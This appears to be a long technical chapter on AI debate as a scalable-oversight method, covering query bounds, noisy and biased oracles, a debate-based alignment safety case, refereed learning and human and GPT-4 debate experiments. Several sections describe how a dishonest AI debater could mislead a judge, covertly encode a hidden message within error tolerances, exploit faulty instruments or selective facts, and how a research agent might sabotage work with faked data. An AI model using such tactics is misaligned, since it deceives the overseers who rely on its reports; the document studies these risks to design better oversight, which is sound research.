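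| Quantity | Formula | Value for $K=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Precision $d$ | $\lceil 150K\rceil$ | 150 |
| Gap at which honest Bob challenges | $1/(2d)$ | 1/300 |
| Gap at which the judge rules for Bob | $1/(4d)$ | 1/600 |
| Judge's queries after a challenge | $192d^2\log 100$ | about 20 million |
| Each debater's samples per step, for $T=1{,}000$ | $192d^2\log(100T)$ | about 50 million |

The logarithms are natural. At one automated test per second, 20 million measurements take 230 days. If each measurement is a patient followed for ten years, no judge could carry them out. The number of measurements grows with the square of $K$, to about 4 billion for the log with 950 normal samples. A dishonest Bob can force the judge to make this many measurements at any time by challenging a true statement.

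The judge could instead run the whole procedure herself. That takes at most $T$ queries and gives the right answer with probability above two thirds, which is better than the debate's 60%. With these constants, the protocol therefore reduces her measurements only if the procedure makes more than about 20 million queries, far more than a meta-analysis of a hundred trials would make.

The query count is this high partly because the proof is loose. With Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the proof would need only a sixth of the queries, about 3.3 million, for the same reliability. But any protocol needs about a million measurements to distinguish a probability of one half from one that is 1/600 higher and be right 95% of the time.

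Irving has also checked the theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the code, explains that the formal version covers correctness, counts only oracle queries as time, and defines the Lipschitz condition a little differently, which slightly strengthens the theorem. In the code that Irving posted in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), the protocol draws the random number itself, so the debaters don't flip a coin together. The figure of 20 million is for the printed protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that the formal constants differ from the printed ones and tell readers to trust the formal ones if in doubt.

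### Room inside the tolerance

The judge has to allow Alice small errors because even honest estimates come from samples. Holland and colleagues calculate what Alice can do with this freedom. In their example, Alice debates whether a bridge is unsafe and also wants to convey that neglected maintenance caused the damage. She encodes this extra message as $Q=+1$ or $Q=-1$. At each step she adds $\Delta Q$, a small shift up or down, to her honest estimate.

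If the shift $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, or 1/2,400 for $K=1$, Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the procedure's own chance of saying "yes". But the entries gradually reveal $Q$. Holland and colleagues prove that the information disclosed grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$ until the judge could know $Q$ completely. Their discussion gives $\Delta T$, but the theorem and its proof have the square, which makes the leak much slower. For entries with a probability near one half, a shift of 1/2,400 reveals about half a millionth of a bit per step, so a yes-or-no message takes around two million steps. A challenge can reveal $Q$ at once, because the judge then sees Alice's exact figure, and its last digits can disclose $Q$.

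As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge a run of $W$ statements that are all biased in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel out over the run, so the judge can detect a bias as small as $1/(d\sqrt W)$. Detecting a bias of 1/2,400 requires a run of 256 statements. The judge has to sample every one of them, which takes about 11 billion measurements in total.

### Queries that cannot be repeated

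The theorem assumes that the judge can repeat a query as often as she likes and that every answer is an independent draw. For a one-off event, she gets only one draw. Suppose Alice gives a volcano a 70% chance of erupting this year and Bob gives it 30%. If one of them is right, a judge who sides with Alice after an eruption and with Bob otherwise will pick the right one 70% of the time. If their figures differed by only 1/600, this method would be right 50.08% of the time. Once the year is over, anyone can look up whether the volcano erupted, but not how likely it was to erupt.

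Other tests destroy or permanently change what they measure. A crash test destroys the car, and a patient who has taken a drug can't go back to never having taken it. The judge can crash other cars of the same model, but then she learns what share of such cars protect their drivers, and the dispute may be about this particular car. Testing the others works if the cars are effectively identical, but it will mislead the judge if Alice picked this car because it has a hairline crack.

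Conditions can also drift, especially over 230 days of testing. If an ageing reagent raises the share of normal readings from 70% to 71% between Alice's estimate and the judge's tests, the change is six times the tolerance for $K=1$, and Alice loses even though she was honest.

Readings taken under the same conditions may share an error even without drift. If the correlation between any two readings is 1%, then no number of readings gives the judge more precision than 100 independent ones would. For a probability near one half, that leaves an uncertainty of about 5 percentage points, or 30 times the tolerance, so 20 million readings would not settle the challenge.

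The same problem affects arguments built from many pieces of evidence. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that an AI could make people overconfident by offering evidence that looks independent but comes from one source. Prover-estimator debate can get stability from a majority vote over independent evidence. However, as *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* points out, its inventors acknowledge that oracle queries can't verify that independence. The judge has to know how people produced the evidence, for instance whether ten laboratories bought the same faulty reagent.

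### Instruments that are wrong

Averaging repeated measurements reduces noise but not bias. If a rare antibody makes the analyzer read "normal" whatever the state of the liver, it will still read "normal" after 20 million tests of a damaged liver. The rules also reward debaters for predicting the analyzer's reading instead of giving the true probability of liver damage. If Alice knows about the antibody and states the true probability, Bob can challenge her, and the judge's measurements will count against her.

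The Lipschitz condition doesn't help here, because it depends on the largest error in any single answer. An analyzer that always gets one patient wrong has an error of 1 on that query, so the bound is $K$, which rules nothing out when $K$ is 1 or more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debate could still work if the oracle gave wrong answers on an arbitrary subset of queries of limited size, or on a randomly selected subset.

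*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protocol for arbitrary errors. Its oracle is human judgement, but the idea also applies to instruments. The protocol assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may choose a set of questions no larger than that fraction and change the oracle's answers to them however he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on any such set.

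With $\varepsilon=1\%$, Bob could rewrite ten of the 1,000 blood readings. If 950 are normal, Alice still has 940 and wins. If 905 are normal, Bob can reduce the count to 895, and Alice loses even if every reading was right. This protects the judge from a few bad readings, but it also means the judge can't confirm a true claim when the result is close.

The fraction also depends on which questions one counts. The analyzer may be wrong about only one patient in a thousand in an ordinary clinic, yet skilled debaters could steer every dispute towards patients with the antibody. Irving notes that developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, but that a low error rate on those questions would still be an assumption. Bob's set of questions is also too large to write out, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, who says for each question whether to reject the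 oracle's answer. The judge samples questions to check that Cliff doesn't reject too many, but Cliff may have to work out much of the debate in advance.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set $\varepsilon$ when many questions have no ground truth, and worried that Bob could use his whole allowance on the few answers that matter to the question under debate. A reply suggested estimating $\varepsilon$ by having larger and more expert teams answer some of the questions again. Failing that, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until debate stopped producing useful work and then lower it a little, though the reply admitted that this "isn't amazing". This second method would show how large $\varepsilon$ can be before debate stops being useful, but it wouldn't measure how much error the oracle actually makes.

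### The experimenter's regress

People can estimate an instrument's error rate by testing it on cases whose answers they already know. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in a 1985 book that there may be no such cases at the frontier of science. His main example was Joseph Weber, a physicist who announced in 1969 that his large aluminium bars had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built similar bars and found nothing. To judge whether a bar worked, physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, which they could find out only with a working bar. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

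The regress does not affect every instrument. Collins also studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser, and everyone there agreed that a laser worked if it could vaporise concrete.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, replied in 1994 that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results even though they did not already know the answer. They fed pulses of known energy into the bars, and Weber's preferred method of analysis detected these less well than his critics' method did. The critics also tried his method on their own data and still found no waves. One of them found an error in Weber's computer program. Weber had also reported signals that coincided with another laboratory's, but a mix-up over time zones meant that the two recordings were hours apart. Collins objected that the pulses were electrical, so the calibration assumed that a gravitational wave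 would act on a bar in a similar way.

Franklin's reply seems right about Weber, since a program error is an error whether or not gravitational waves exist. But Collins is right that a calibration depends on how closely the test signal resembles the real one. Physicists later tested the people as well as the instruments. In September 2010 a small team secretly added a false signal to the data of the LIGO and Virgo detectors. Their colleagues found it and prepared a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake. Bob uses the same method with Alice when he plants a question whose answer he already knows.

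In a debate, Bob can use the same methods against the analyzer by asking the judge to run it on reference samples or compare it with an instrument that works on a different principle. Each check requires more queries from her, and the result depends on references she has to accept without further testing.

A judge who can't tell where a method fails may still know where people have tested it. One commenter on a UK AISI post gave the example of Newton's physics. People knew the speeds and lengths at which they had tested it long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Debaters could argue that a question falls outside the tested range, and the judge would then leave it open. Another commenter had objected that an AI relying on Newton's physics for every physics question would be a disaster, especially with adversaries around. The proposal avoids this, but the AIs may know the better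 theory while people can't use it, a drawback the proposal's author accepts.

### Experiments in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The safety case covers empirical questions, such as how best to remove a skill from a model, but not value judgements. The agent works in an offline data centre, for 12 hours in the paper's example, and may use the computers there without restriction. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

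Debate covers both the experiments and the paper. While the agent works, debaters argue over whether each action is the right next step, and the developers keep training the agent on the verdicts. A separately trained checker then debates the finished paper $n$ times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues count faked data and misleading experimental set-ups as sabotage. They argue that effective sabotage would take several bad actions, and that continued training would keep the agent's error rate too low for it to take that many in one run.

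Repeating the debate helps only if the judge's mistakes are independent. If each of ten debates independently has an even chance of exposing a faked result, the paper passes all ten about once in a thousand times, but if the judges share a blind spot that hides the fake, it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones, and they expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that systematic errors could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

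The experiments in this safety case are among the easiest to check because they are computer runs, which a developer who has saved the code, data and random seed can usually repeat almost exactly. Even so, Buhl and colleagues leave out the computing time for experiments when they estimate the size of the tasks. The full computation that debate is supposed to shorten has human judgements at the end of every branch and no separate step for rerunning an experiment.

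Laboratory work would not fit this arrangement. To test a blood sample, the agent would have to send instructions out of the data centre during the run, and somebody would have to carry them out and send back the reading. Buhl and colleagues argue that a few mistakes can do little harm, but their argument depends partly on the agent being unable to affect anything outside the data centre until it delivers its paper.

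## How many experiments the judge must run

When an experiment needs a laboratory, a judge will want to run as few as possible. Suppose a biologist wants to know which of two AI models more accurately predicts whether two proteins bind to each other. To check a single pair, she can have to make and purify both proteins and then image them with cryo-EM, which is electron microscopy on frozen samples. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, ask how few of these experiments the judge needs to run if two competing debaters help her and at least one is honest.

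### Choosing between two models

The judge can run both models, $h_0$ and $h_1$, on any input $x$. The true answer is $f(x)$, and finding it takes an experiment. A probability distribution $D$ describes which inputs matter and how much. For yes-or-no answers, the loss of a model is the share of inputs it gets wrong:

$$L(h)=\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq f(x)].$$

The judge has to pick a model $h_\rho$, where $\rho$ is 0 or 1, such that

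$$\Pr\big[L(h_\rho)\le \alpha\cdot\min(L(h_0),L(h_1))+\eta\big]\ \ge\ 1-\beta,$$

whatever the true answers are and whatever the dishonest debater does. Here $\eta$ is the additive error she accepts, $\alpha$ is the multiplicative error, and $\beta$ is the chance of failure. With $\alpha=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, her choice may be up to one percentage point worse than the better model. If the models are wrong 10% and 10.5% of the time, either will do. If they are wrong 10% and 12% of the time, she must pick the first.

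Without help, the judge would draw protein pairs at random, run the experiment for each and count the models' errors. The number of experiments grows as $1/\eta^2$, so an error $\eta$ of 0.01 requires roughly 10,000, which is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. If the models disagree about every pair and their error rates differ by exactly one percentage point, she would identify the better model about 84% of the time with 10,000 experiments, and would need about 27,000 to reach 95%.

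With two debaters, Canetti and colleagues' protocol for additive error works as follows.

1. The judge draws on the order of $1/\eta^2$ inputs from $D$ and sends the list to Alice and Bob.
2. Alice and Bob each report the true answer for every input.
3. Where they agree, the judge accepts the answer. It must be right, because one of them is honest.
4. The first time they disagree, she runs that one experiment herself. From then on she uses only the answers of the debater who was right.
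5. She picks the model with fewer errors on the list.

A dishonest debater can report the truth, which does no harm, or lie and lose all influence over the remaining answers. The judge runs at most one experiment, and none if the debaters never disagree.

### One prover instead of two

A judge with only one prover has nobody else to expose a lie, so she has to hide some tests of her own. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020), the judge first obtains some randomly drawn inputs with their true answers. She shuffles these inputs into a much longer list and asks the prover for the answer to every one. The prover can't tell which answers she already knows. If any reply contradicts a known answer, she rejects the whole list.

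The number of hidden samples grows as $1/\eta$, which is 100 for an error of 0.01, but the constants matter here too. Suppose one model makes 100 more errors than the other on 10,000 pairs. Each lie about a pair on which the models disagree moves one error from one model to the other, so 50 lies can erase the gap. With 100 hidden samples, the judge catches such a prover about 40% of the time. She needs about 600 to catch him 95% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues' own protocol also lets the judge train a new model on the prover's answers. Their formula, $4\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$, gives 1,476 samples for an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a failure probability $\delta$ of 5%.

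If there is only one prover and the judge catches it lying, she has no verdict and must start again or give up, whereas with two debaters she still has the honest one's answers. But somebody has to run the experiments in every case, as the rough totals for an error of 0.01 show.

| Help | Judge's experiments | Provers' experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| One prover | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
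| Two competing debaters | At most 1 | 10,000 each | Up to 20,001 |

Competition between the debaters reduces the number of experiments the judge must run from 10,000 to one, but doubles the total number run. This is worthwhile if the debaters already have the data or can collect it much more cheaply than she can. They could also save money by sharing a laboratory, but then a faulty instrument would give both the same wrong answers, and she would never think to test them.

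In all three arrangements, the judge can skip pairs on which the models agree, since the truth about those pairs can't favour either model. If the models disagree about 4% of pairs, only 400 of the 10,000 need an experiment.

Canetti and colleagues reduce the number of experiments further by also allowing a multiplicative error, $\alpha=1+\varepsilon$. If the worse model has more than $1+\varepsilon$ times the loss of the better one, then the better one is wrong on less than $1/(2+\varepsilon)$ of the pairs on which the models disagree. For $\varepsilon=1$, this bound is one third, and by Hoeffding's inequality 54 experiments distinguish it from one half with 95% confidence. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 48%, and the same calculation gives about 2,600 experiments. The additive error $\eta$ now affects only how many pairs the judge has to run through the two models, which takes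 her little effort. But if she runs only 54 experiments, she may end up with a model that is wrong nearly twice as often as the better one, plus $\eta$.

### Models that almost never disagree

Suppose one model is wrong about one pair in a million and the other about three. They can disagree about at most four pairs in a million, so a random list of 10,000 pairs has at most a 4% chance of including a disagreement. Allowing the judge an additive error of 0.01 doesn't help it find the better model, because either choice would be acceptable. Canetti and colleagues point out that this allowance also gives developers no reason to improve a model whose loss is already below 0.01, and therefore study the case $\eta=0$, where the judge must find the better model up to a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, however small both losses are.

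The judge now needs a random sample of the disagreements, but she can't find them herself, and a dishonest debater would show her only the ones that favour his model. A protocol called certifiable sampling solves this. Say there are $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) equally important pairs, and the models disagree on 3,000 of them. The judge picks a random number from 1 to 3,000, such as 1,742, and asks each debater for disagreement number 1,742 in alphabetical order. Alice names a pair. The judge runs both models on it to confirm that they disagree, and then has to check that exactly 1,741 disagreements come before it.

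The debaters settle this count by repeatedly halving the set of pairs, as in the debate about prime numbers. After 40 rounds they reach a single pair, and the judge runs both models on it. She can verify the total of 3,000 in the same way. If some pairs matter more than others, the debaters add up probabilities instead of counting pairs.

The judge could establish where the models disagree alone and without experiments, by running each model a trillion times, so this is a derivable fact. Only the true answers for the sampled pairs are world-only facts, which take experiments to learn. For $\varepsilon=1$, Hoeffding's inequality again gives about 54 experiments, although the printed protocol has more generous constants and uses about 430. If the judge runs them herself, the debaters don't need to run any. The total is then far below the 10,000 experiments in the simple protocol, because the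 debaters find the pairs worth testing.

Predictions can also be numbers, such as the strength of a bond. A model may then be slightly wrong about many pairs or very wrong about one, and testing a randomly chosen disagreement would probably miss that one pair. Canetti and colleagues sample pairs with probability proportional to the distance between the two models' predictions, and compare each model's share of their combined error. If one model has more than $3+\varepsilon$ times the loss of the other, the triangle inequality implies that the average distance between their predictions is more than $2+\varepsilon$ times the better model's loss. The better model's share of the combined error is then below $1/(2+\varepsilon)$, and so below one half. The guarantee is weaker than for yes-or-no answers, because the judge may choose a model with about three times the better model's loss.

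### When one experiment is not enough

The judge needs only one experiment because she can choose which one to run. Judges can't always choose; an astronomer, for example, has to learn from the supernovae that happen. Canetti and colleagues prove that if the judge sees true answers only for inputs drawn at random from $D$, she needs at least $c/\eta$ labelled samples, for some constant $c$, to succeed two thirds of the time. The bound holds for any $\alpha$, even if the debaters can run unlimited experiments and everyone knows $D$ and exactly how both models work.

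The proof resembles the argument about the hidden coin. Suppose two models differ on a single input, whose probability is just over $\eta$, and one of them is always right. The dishonest debater behaves exactly as an honest debater would if the other model were always right. Until the judge draws that input, she can't tell which model is right. For $\eta=0.01$, she needs 41 draws to be right two thirds of the time.

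Similarly, a judge who can order any experiment but knows $D$ only by drawing inputs from it needs at least $c/\eta$ draws, even if she already knows the true answer for every input. This bound therefore concerns knowledge of which inputs matter and doesn't force her to run more experiments. She can achieve an additive error of zero only if she can both order experiments and look up how probable each input is.

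Certifiable sampling also requires a lot of work from the debaters. If they can learn about the models only by running them, any protocol with $\eta=0$ may require on the order of $2^d$ runs, where $d$ is the number of bits in an input. For 100 bits, this is about $10^{30}$ runs. So many may be needed because two models might each answer "yes" to only one secret input, which the debaters would have to search for.

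Giving the debaters the models' code doesn't solve the problem in general. Canetti and colleagues show this with 3-SAT, which asks whether any setting of the variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. The two models, $h_0$ and $h_1$, are the formula with the added condition that the first variable is true or false, respectively. A coin toss decides which model is the ground truth, and then the protocol is run. If some setting satisfies the formula, the models differ, one has zero loss, and the judge must pick it at least two thirds of the time. If no setting does, both models always answer "no" and the judge can match the coin only half the time. Repeating the protocol shows which case holds, so it solves 3-SAT. If 3-SAT takes exponential time, as theorists generally assume, then the debaters or the judge must take exponential time too.

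These bounds apply to the worst case with $\eta=0$. If an additive error $\eta>0$ is allowed, the debaters' work grows only as $1/\eta^2$. The debaters can also work quickly with $\eta=0$ if the models are simple enough. For example, if each model depends on only ten known bits of the input and $D$ is uniform, the debaters need to consider at most 20 bits, which have about a million settings.

### An honest debater and a repeatable experiment

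The theorems assume that at least one debater follows the protocol. Canetti and colleagues argue that the guarantees often seem to hold when both debaters are strategic and have opposite goals. Their evidence includes a related protocol for outsourced computing that competing providers use commercially. But a computer can repeat a disputed calculation exactly, and the proof that one query is enough requires that an experiment can be repeated exactly too.

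Suppose each experiment gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Bob wants to mislead the judge, so he repeats every experiment until he is sure of the result and at first reports only the truth. Alice is honest but runs each experiment once, and she makes her first mistake after about 20 pairs. The judge tests that pair, and 95% of the time the result supports Bob. When it does, the judge takes the remaining answers, nearly 10,000, from Bob, who can make them up. To prevent this, the judge would have to give debaters more than one chance and repeat disputed experiments, which would again require the repeated sampling that noisy oracles need.

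The choice of $D$ also matters. If the biologist draws the test pairs from well-studied human proteins but will use the model on viruses, the protocol may correctly select the model that does better on $D$ even though it is worse for her purpose. The debaters could tell her this, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

### Showing that no better model exists

Goldwasser and colleagues mainly study a harder claim, that a model is close to the best in some large class. Measuring one model's loss takes on the order of $1/\eta^2$ labelled samples, however large the class is. But a judge who measures a loss of 15% still doesn't know whether another model in the class would have done much better. They call a protocol for settling this question "PAC verification". PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theory of learning from random samples.

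In some cases, a prover can supply a short certificate that every model in the class has a high loss. Consider rules that predict recovery for every patient whose dose is above some threshold. Suppose 10% of patients took less than 20 milligrams and recovered, and another 10% took more than 30 and didn't. A rule that is right about anyone in the first group has a threshold below 20, so it is wrong about everyone in the second group. Every rule is therefore wrong at least 10% of the time. The judge can verify this with a modest number of samples by checking the sizes of the two groups, without examining every possible threshold.

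For a class that combines $d$ such thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the judge needs about $\sqrt d$ samples to verify that a model's loss is at most twice the smallest possible, whereas finding such a model takes about $d$. With 10,000 thresholds, this is roughly 100 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. But they also construct a class for which verification takes about as many samples as learning, so a prover doesn't always save the judge experiments. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) provides general tools for building verification protocols and applies them to further classes of yes-or-no functions.

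Goldwasser and colleagues hope that scientists will use PAC verification to check some studies without repeating them in full. Their example is a study that finds more cancer among people who play the accordion. Accordion players may just be older, so the researchers have to show that no explanation based on age predicts cancer better. Negative results have the same form. For example, the claim that no genetic variant on a chromosome is associated with a disease means that no rule based on one of those variants predicts the disease noticeably better than a rule that ignores them all.

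*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reports that very little earlier work analyzes learning through debate. In its model, the learner doesn't know in advance how the judge decides, and each round provides one verdict on a new input. The paper measures success by the number of mistakes, not the number of experiments.

### When the debaters choose the facts

In refereed learning, the judge draws the test inputs at random, so neither debater can select convenient ones. In Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, the debaters choose which features of the world to reveal. The judge's one test deters lies, but it doesn't protect her from a misleading selection of true facts. She can hear only $N$ facts from each side, and she treats them as if nobody had selected them.

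Some questions favour one side from the start. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 11 of its bolts are sound, each bolt independently has an even chance of being sound, and each debater has five turns. All 11 bolts are sound. The honest debater reveals five of them, while the opponent gives irrelevant facts. Six bolts remain unchecked, so the judge gives the bridge a $1/2^6$, or 1 in 64, chance of being safe.

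A debater can also stall by revealing a fact that looks fatal to the opponent's case until the opponent explains it. For example, if a freezer failed overnight, the blood samples kept in it seem worthless until the opponent reveals that somebody had moved them the day before. Each such exchange uses up one of the honest debater's turns, or several if the explanation takes several facts.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for unreliable debates by swapping the order of the speakers. If the debater who speaks last gains a large advantage, the outcome probably doesn't track the truth. But a small advantage doesn't show that the debate is reliable. In the odd-or-even question with one feature left hidden, the judge may remain at 50% whoever speaks last.

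The outlook is better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence. Each fact then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the fact is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". The judge multiplies her initial odds by the ratios of all the facts she hears:

$$\text{final odds}=\text{initial odds}\times r_1\times r_2\times\cdots\times r_{2N}.$$

Both debaters do best to reveal their strongest evidence first, and speaking order no longer matters. But a few facts can still mislead the judge. Suppose a drug starts with even odds of working. Alice has 20 weak results in its favour, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5, and Bob has two strong results against it, each of which divides them by 5. If each debater has two turns, the final odds are $1.5^2/5^2=0.09$, and the judge gives the drug an 8% chance of working. With all 22 results, the odds would be about 133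 to 1 in its favour. No result that a debater holds back can be stronger than the last one that debater revealed. If the judge also knows how many results exist, she can at least see that the ones left out might change the answer.

A few facts are enough when the influence of later features falls off quickly. Kovařík and Carey consider a world in which feature $i$ can change the answer by at most $L/2^i$ and each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature. After $N$ turns each, the error is at most

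$$\frac{L}{2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 turns each, this is less than a thousandth of $L$. The debaters need to know which features matter most, however, and for proteins this may itself take experiments. Changing one amino acid out of hundreds can stop two proteins from binding, and it may be far along the chain from the place where they touch.

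## Controlled experiments with judges who lack information

The theorems about debate assume that the honest debater plays perfectly and that the judge applies the rules without error. Experiments have to use real debaters and judges. In most experiments, the debaters can see a picture or a text that the judge can't.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed giving debaters information the judge lacks, as a stand-in for debaters who reason better than the judge. They also limited how much the debaters could reveal, because otherwise the debaters could show the judge everything.

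This substitution reverses the argument from cost, which treats missing facts as work that hasn't been done. But a judge can fill a gap in facts by reading the story, whereas seeing a proof again may not help her if she can't follow it. Hidden information is a worse handicap than weak reasoning in one respect, because the judge can't check a claim about something she can't see, as with the hidden coin. It is milder in another, because once a debater shows her the right passage, she may understand it as well as the debater does. These experiments therefore test whether debaters bring out the right evidence and whether the judge uses it. They are much less informative about whether she could follow reasoning that is beyond her.

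### Six pixels of a digit

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image that the judge doesn't see. One debater defends the true digit and the other a false one. They take turns revealing one pixel at a time, until four or six are revealed, and they can't fake a pixel's value. The judge scores each digit based on the revealed pixels, and the debater whose digit scores higher wins.

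Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. They used a search program instead of trained debaters. Before each move, it simulated 10,000 continuations and evaluated them with the judge's own scores. It could therefore compute exactly how the judge would react to any set of pixels, which made the debaters' play close to perfect.

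| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column shows how much it matters that the liar has to name a digit before the first pixel. Without this rule, the liar wins whenever the judge's best guess is wrong, so he can start by making a 3 look like an 8, then switch to a 5 if the pixels favour it. With the rule, Irving and colleagues ran a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as an honest win only if the honest debater won all nine. This is a fair comparison with the judge alone, since a digit that beats the other nine on the same pixels is the judge's best guess. With six pixels and a committed liar, the honest debater did slightly better moving second (90.4% wins) than moving first (87.4%).

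Revealing a pixel can be treated as querying a world oracle that gives a certified answer. The judge learns fewer than 1% of the image's 784 pixels, without having to trust either debater about their values. But the debaters choose the queries, and the judge interprets the answers as if the queries were random.

The rules also let debaters reveal only pixels with ink on them. Irving and colleagues think this explains why the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, since it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, for example. An honest debater could refute the 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules don't allow this. An oracle whose reports are all true can still mislead a judge if it reports only one kind of result.

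### Judges with too little time to read

Most later experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The earliest of these studies let the judge see the story but gave her too little time to read it.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Reading a whole story at 250 words a minute would take 20 minutes. The workers had all the relevant information and lacked only time, which is the situation the argument from cost describes.

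In one condition, the workers saw only the story. In a second, they also saw short snippets that writers had picked from it to support each of two possible answers. In a third, they saw the snippets and the writers' arguments for both answers. Workers were most accurate in the second condition, so the snippets helped but the arguments brought no further gain. About a quarter of those surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

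One possible explanation was that nobody had replied to the misleading arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also selected the 16 best judges from a pool of 32 and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and snippets, 72.8% when they also saw arguments, and 72.2% after the counterarguments. The differences were not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the arguments still made no reliable difference.

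These are weak tests of debate because the writers never had a real exchange and the judges could search the story themselves. But they show that a judge who is short of time can benefit from being pointed to the right passage, and that adding an argument about the passage may not help any further.

### Judges who never saw the text

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of text from the story, which the software highlighted as a genuine quote. The judge asked questions and decided when to stop. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

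The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Michael and colleagues added this penalty because debaters with unlimited time could reveal the whole story. Revealing an average story of 27,700 characters, at 500 quoted characters per round, would take about 55 rounds and lower the judge's score by more than 2.5 points. A judge who gave each answer 50% without hearing any debate would lose only one point. In effect, the penalty deducts points for queries. The debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, or just under 1,000 characters.

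Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used copies of GPT-4-Turbo as debaters. The debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that another model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater in each. The judges were other language models or trained people. The first row below comes from Michael and colleagues, and the other two come from Khan and colleagues.

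| Debaters and judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, judged by people | 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, judged by people | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |

Debate beat consultancy in all three comparisons. The first comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues started collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June, and the participants changed in between. Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 as a debater and found no difference between debate (78% accuracy) and consultancy (80%).

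The last column is the most relevant to the difference between missing facts and missing reasoning. GPT-4-Turbo answers far better with the story than after a debate about it, so a judge who can get the text should just read it, but a judge who lacks reasoning power has no equivalent option. Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that repeatable tests of expertise are hard to construct, and that reading comprehension with a "blind judge" is a common proxy.

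Khan and colleagues also compared judges who could question the debaters between rounds with judges who could only read the transcript. Human judges were equally accurate either way. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let a judge steer the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. But even a judge who could ask questions had to rely on the debaters to look things up, because she could not search the story herself.

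More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made her less accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained its debaters. On harder questions, its judge was right 65.7% of the time after a debate, compared with 56.7% after a single consultancy. Much of this gain came from hearing both sides, since accuracy was 62.0% when the judge read a separate case for each answer, with no replies. On easier questions, accuracy was almost the same with debate (82.5%) as with separate cases (82.2%).

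### What a verified quote certifies

In the study by Khan and colleagues, software compares each quote with the story and marks it as verified if the words match exactly. The judge is instructed to trust only verified quotes. This tool is a small world oracle that neither debater can influence. It always gives the same answer for the same quote, and it takes almost no computation.

Khan and colleagues compared debates with only arguments, debates with only quotes, and the normal version with both, using GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Free text gave the dishonest debater more room to persuade, as it may also have done in Parrish and colleagues' experiments.

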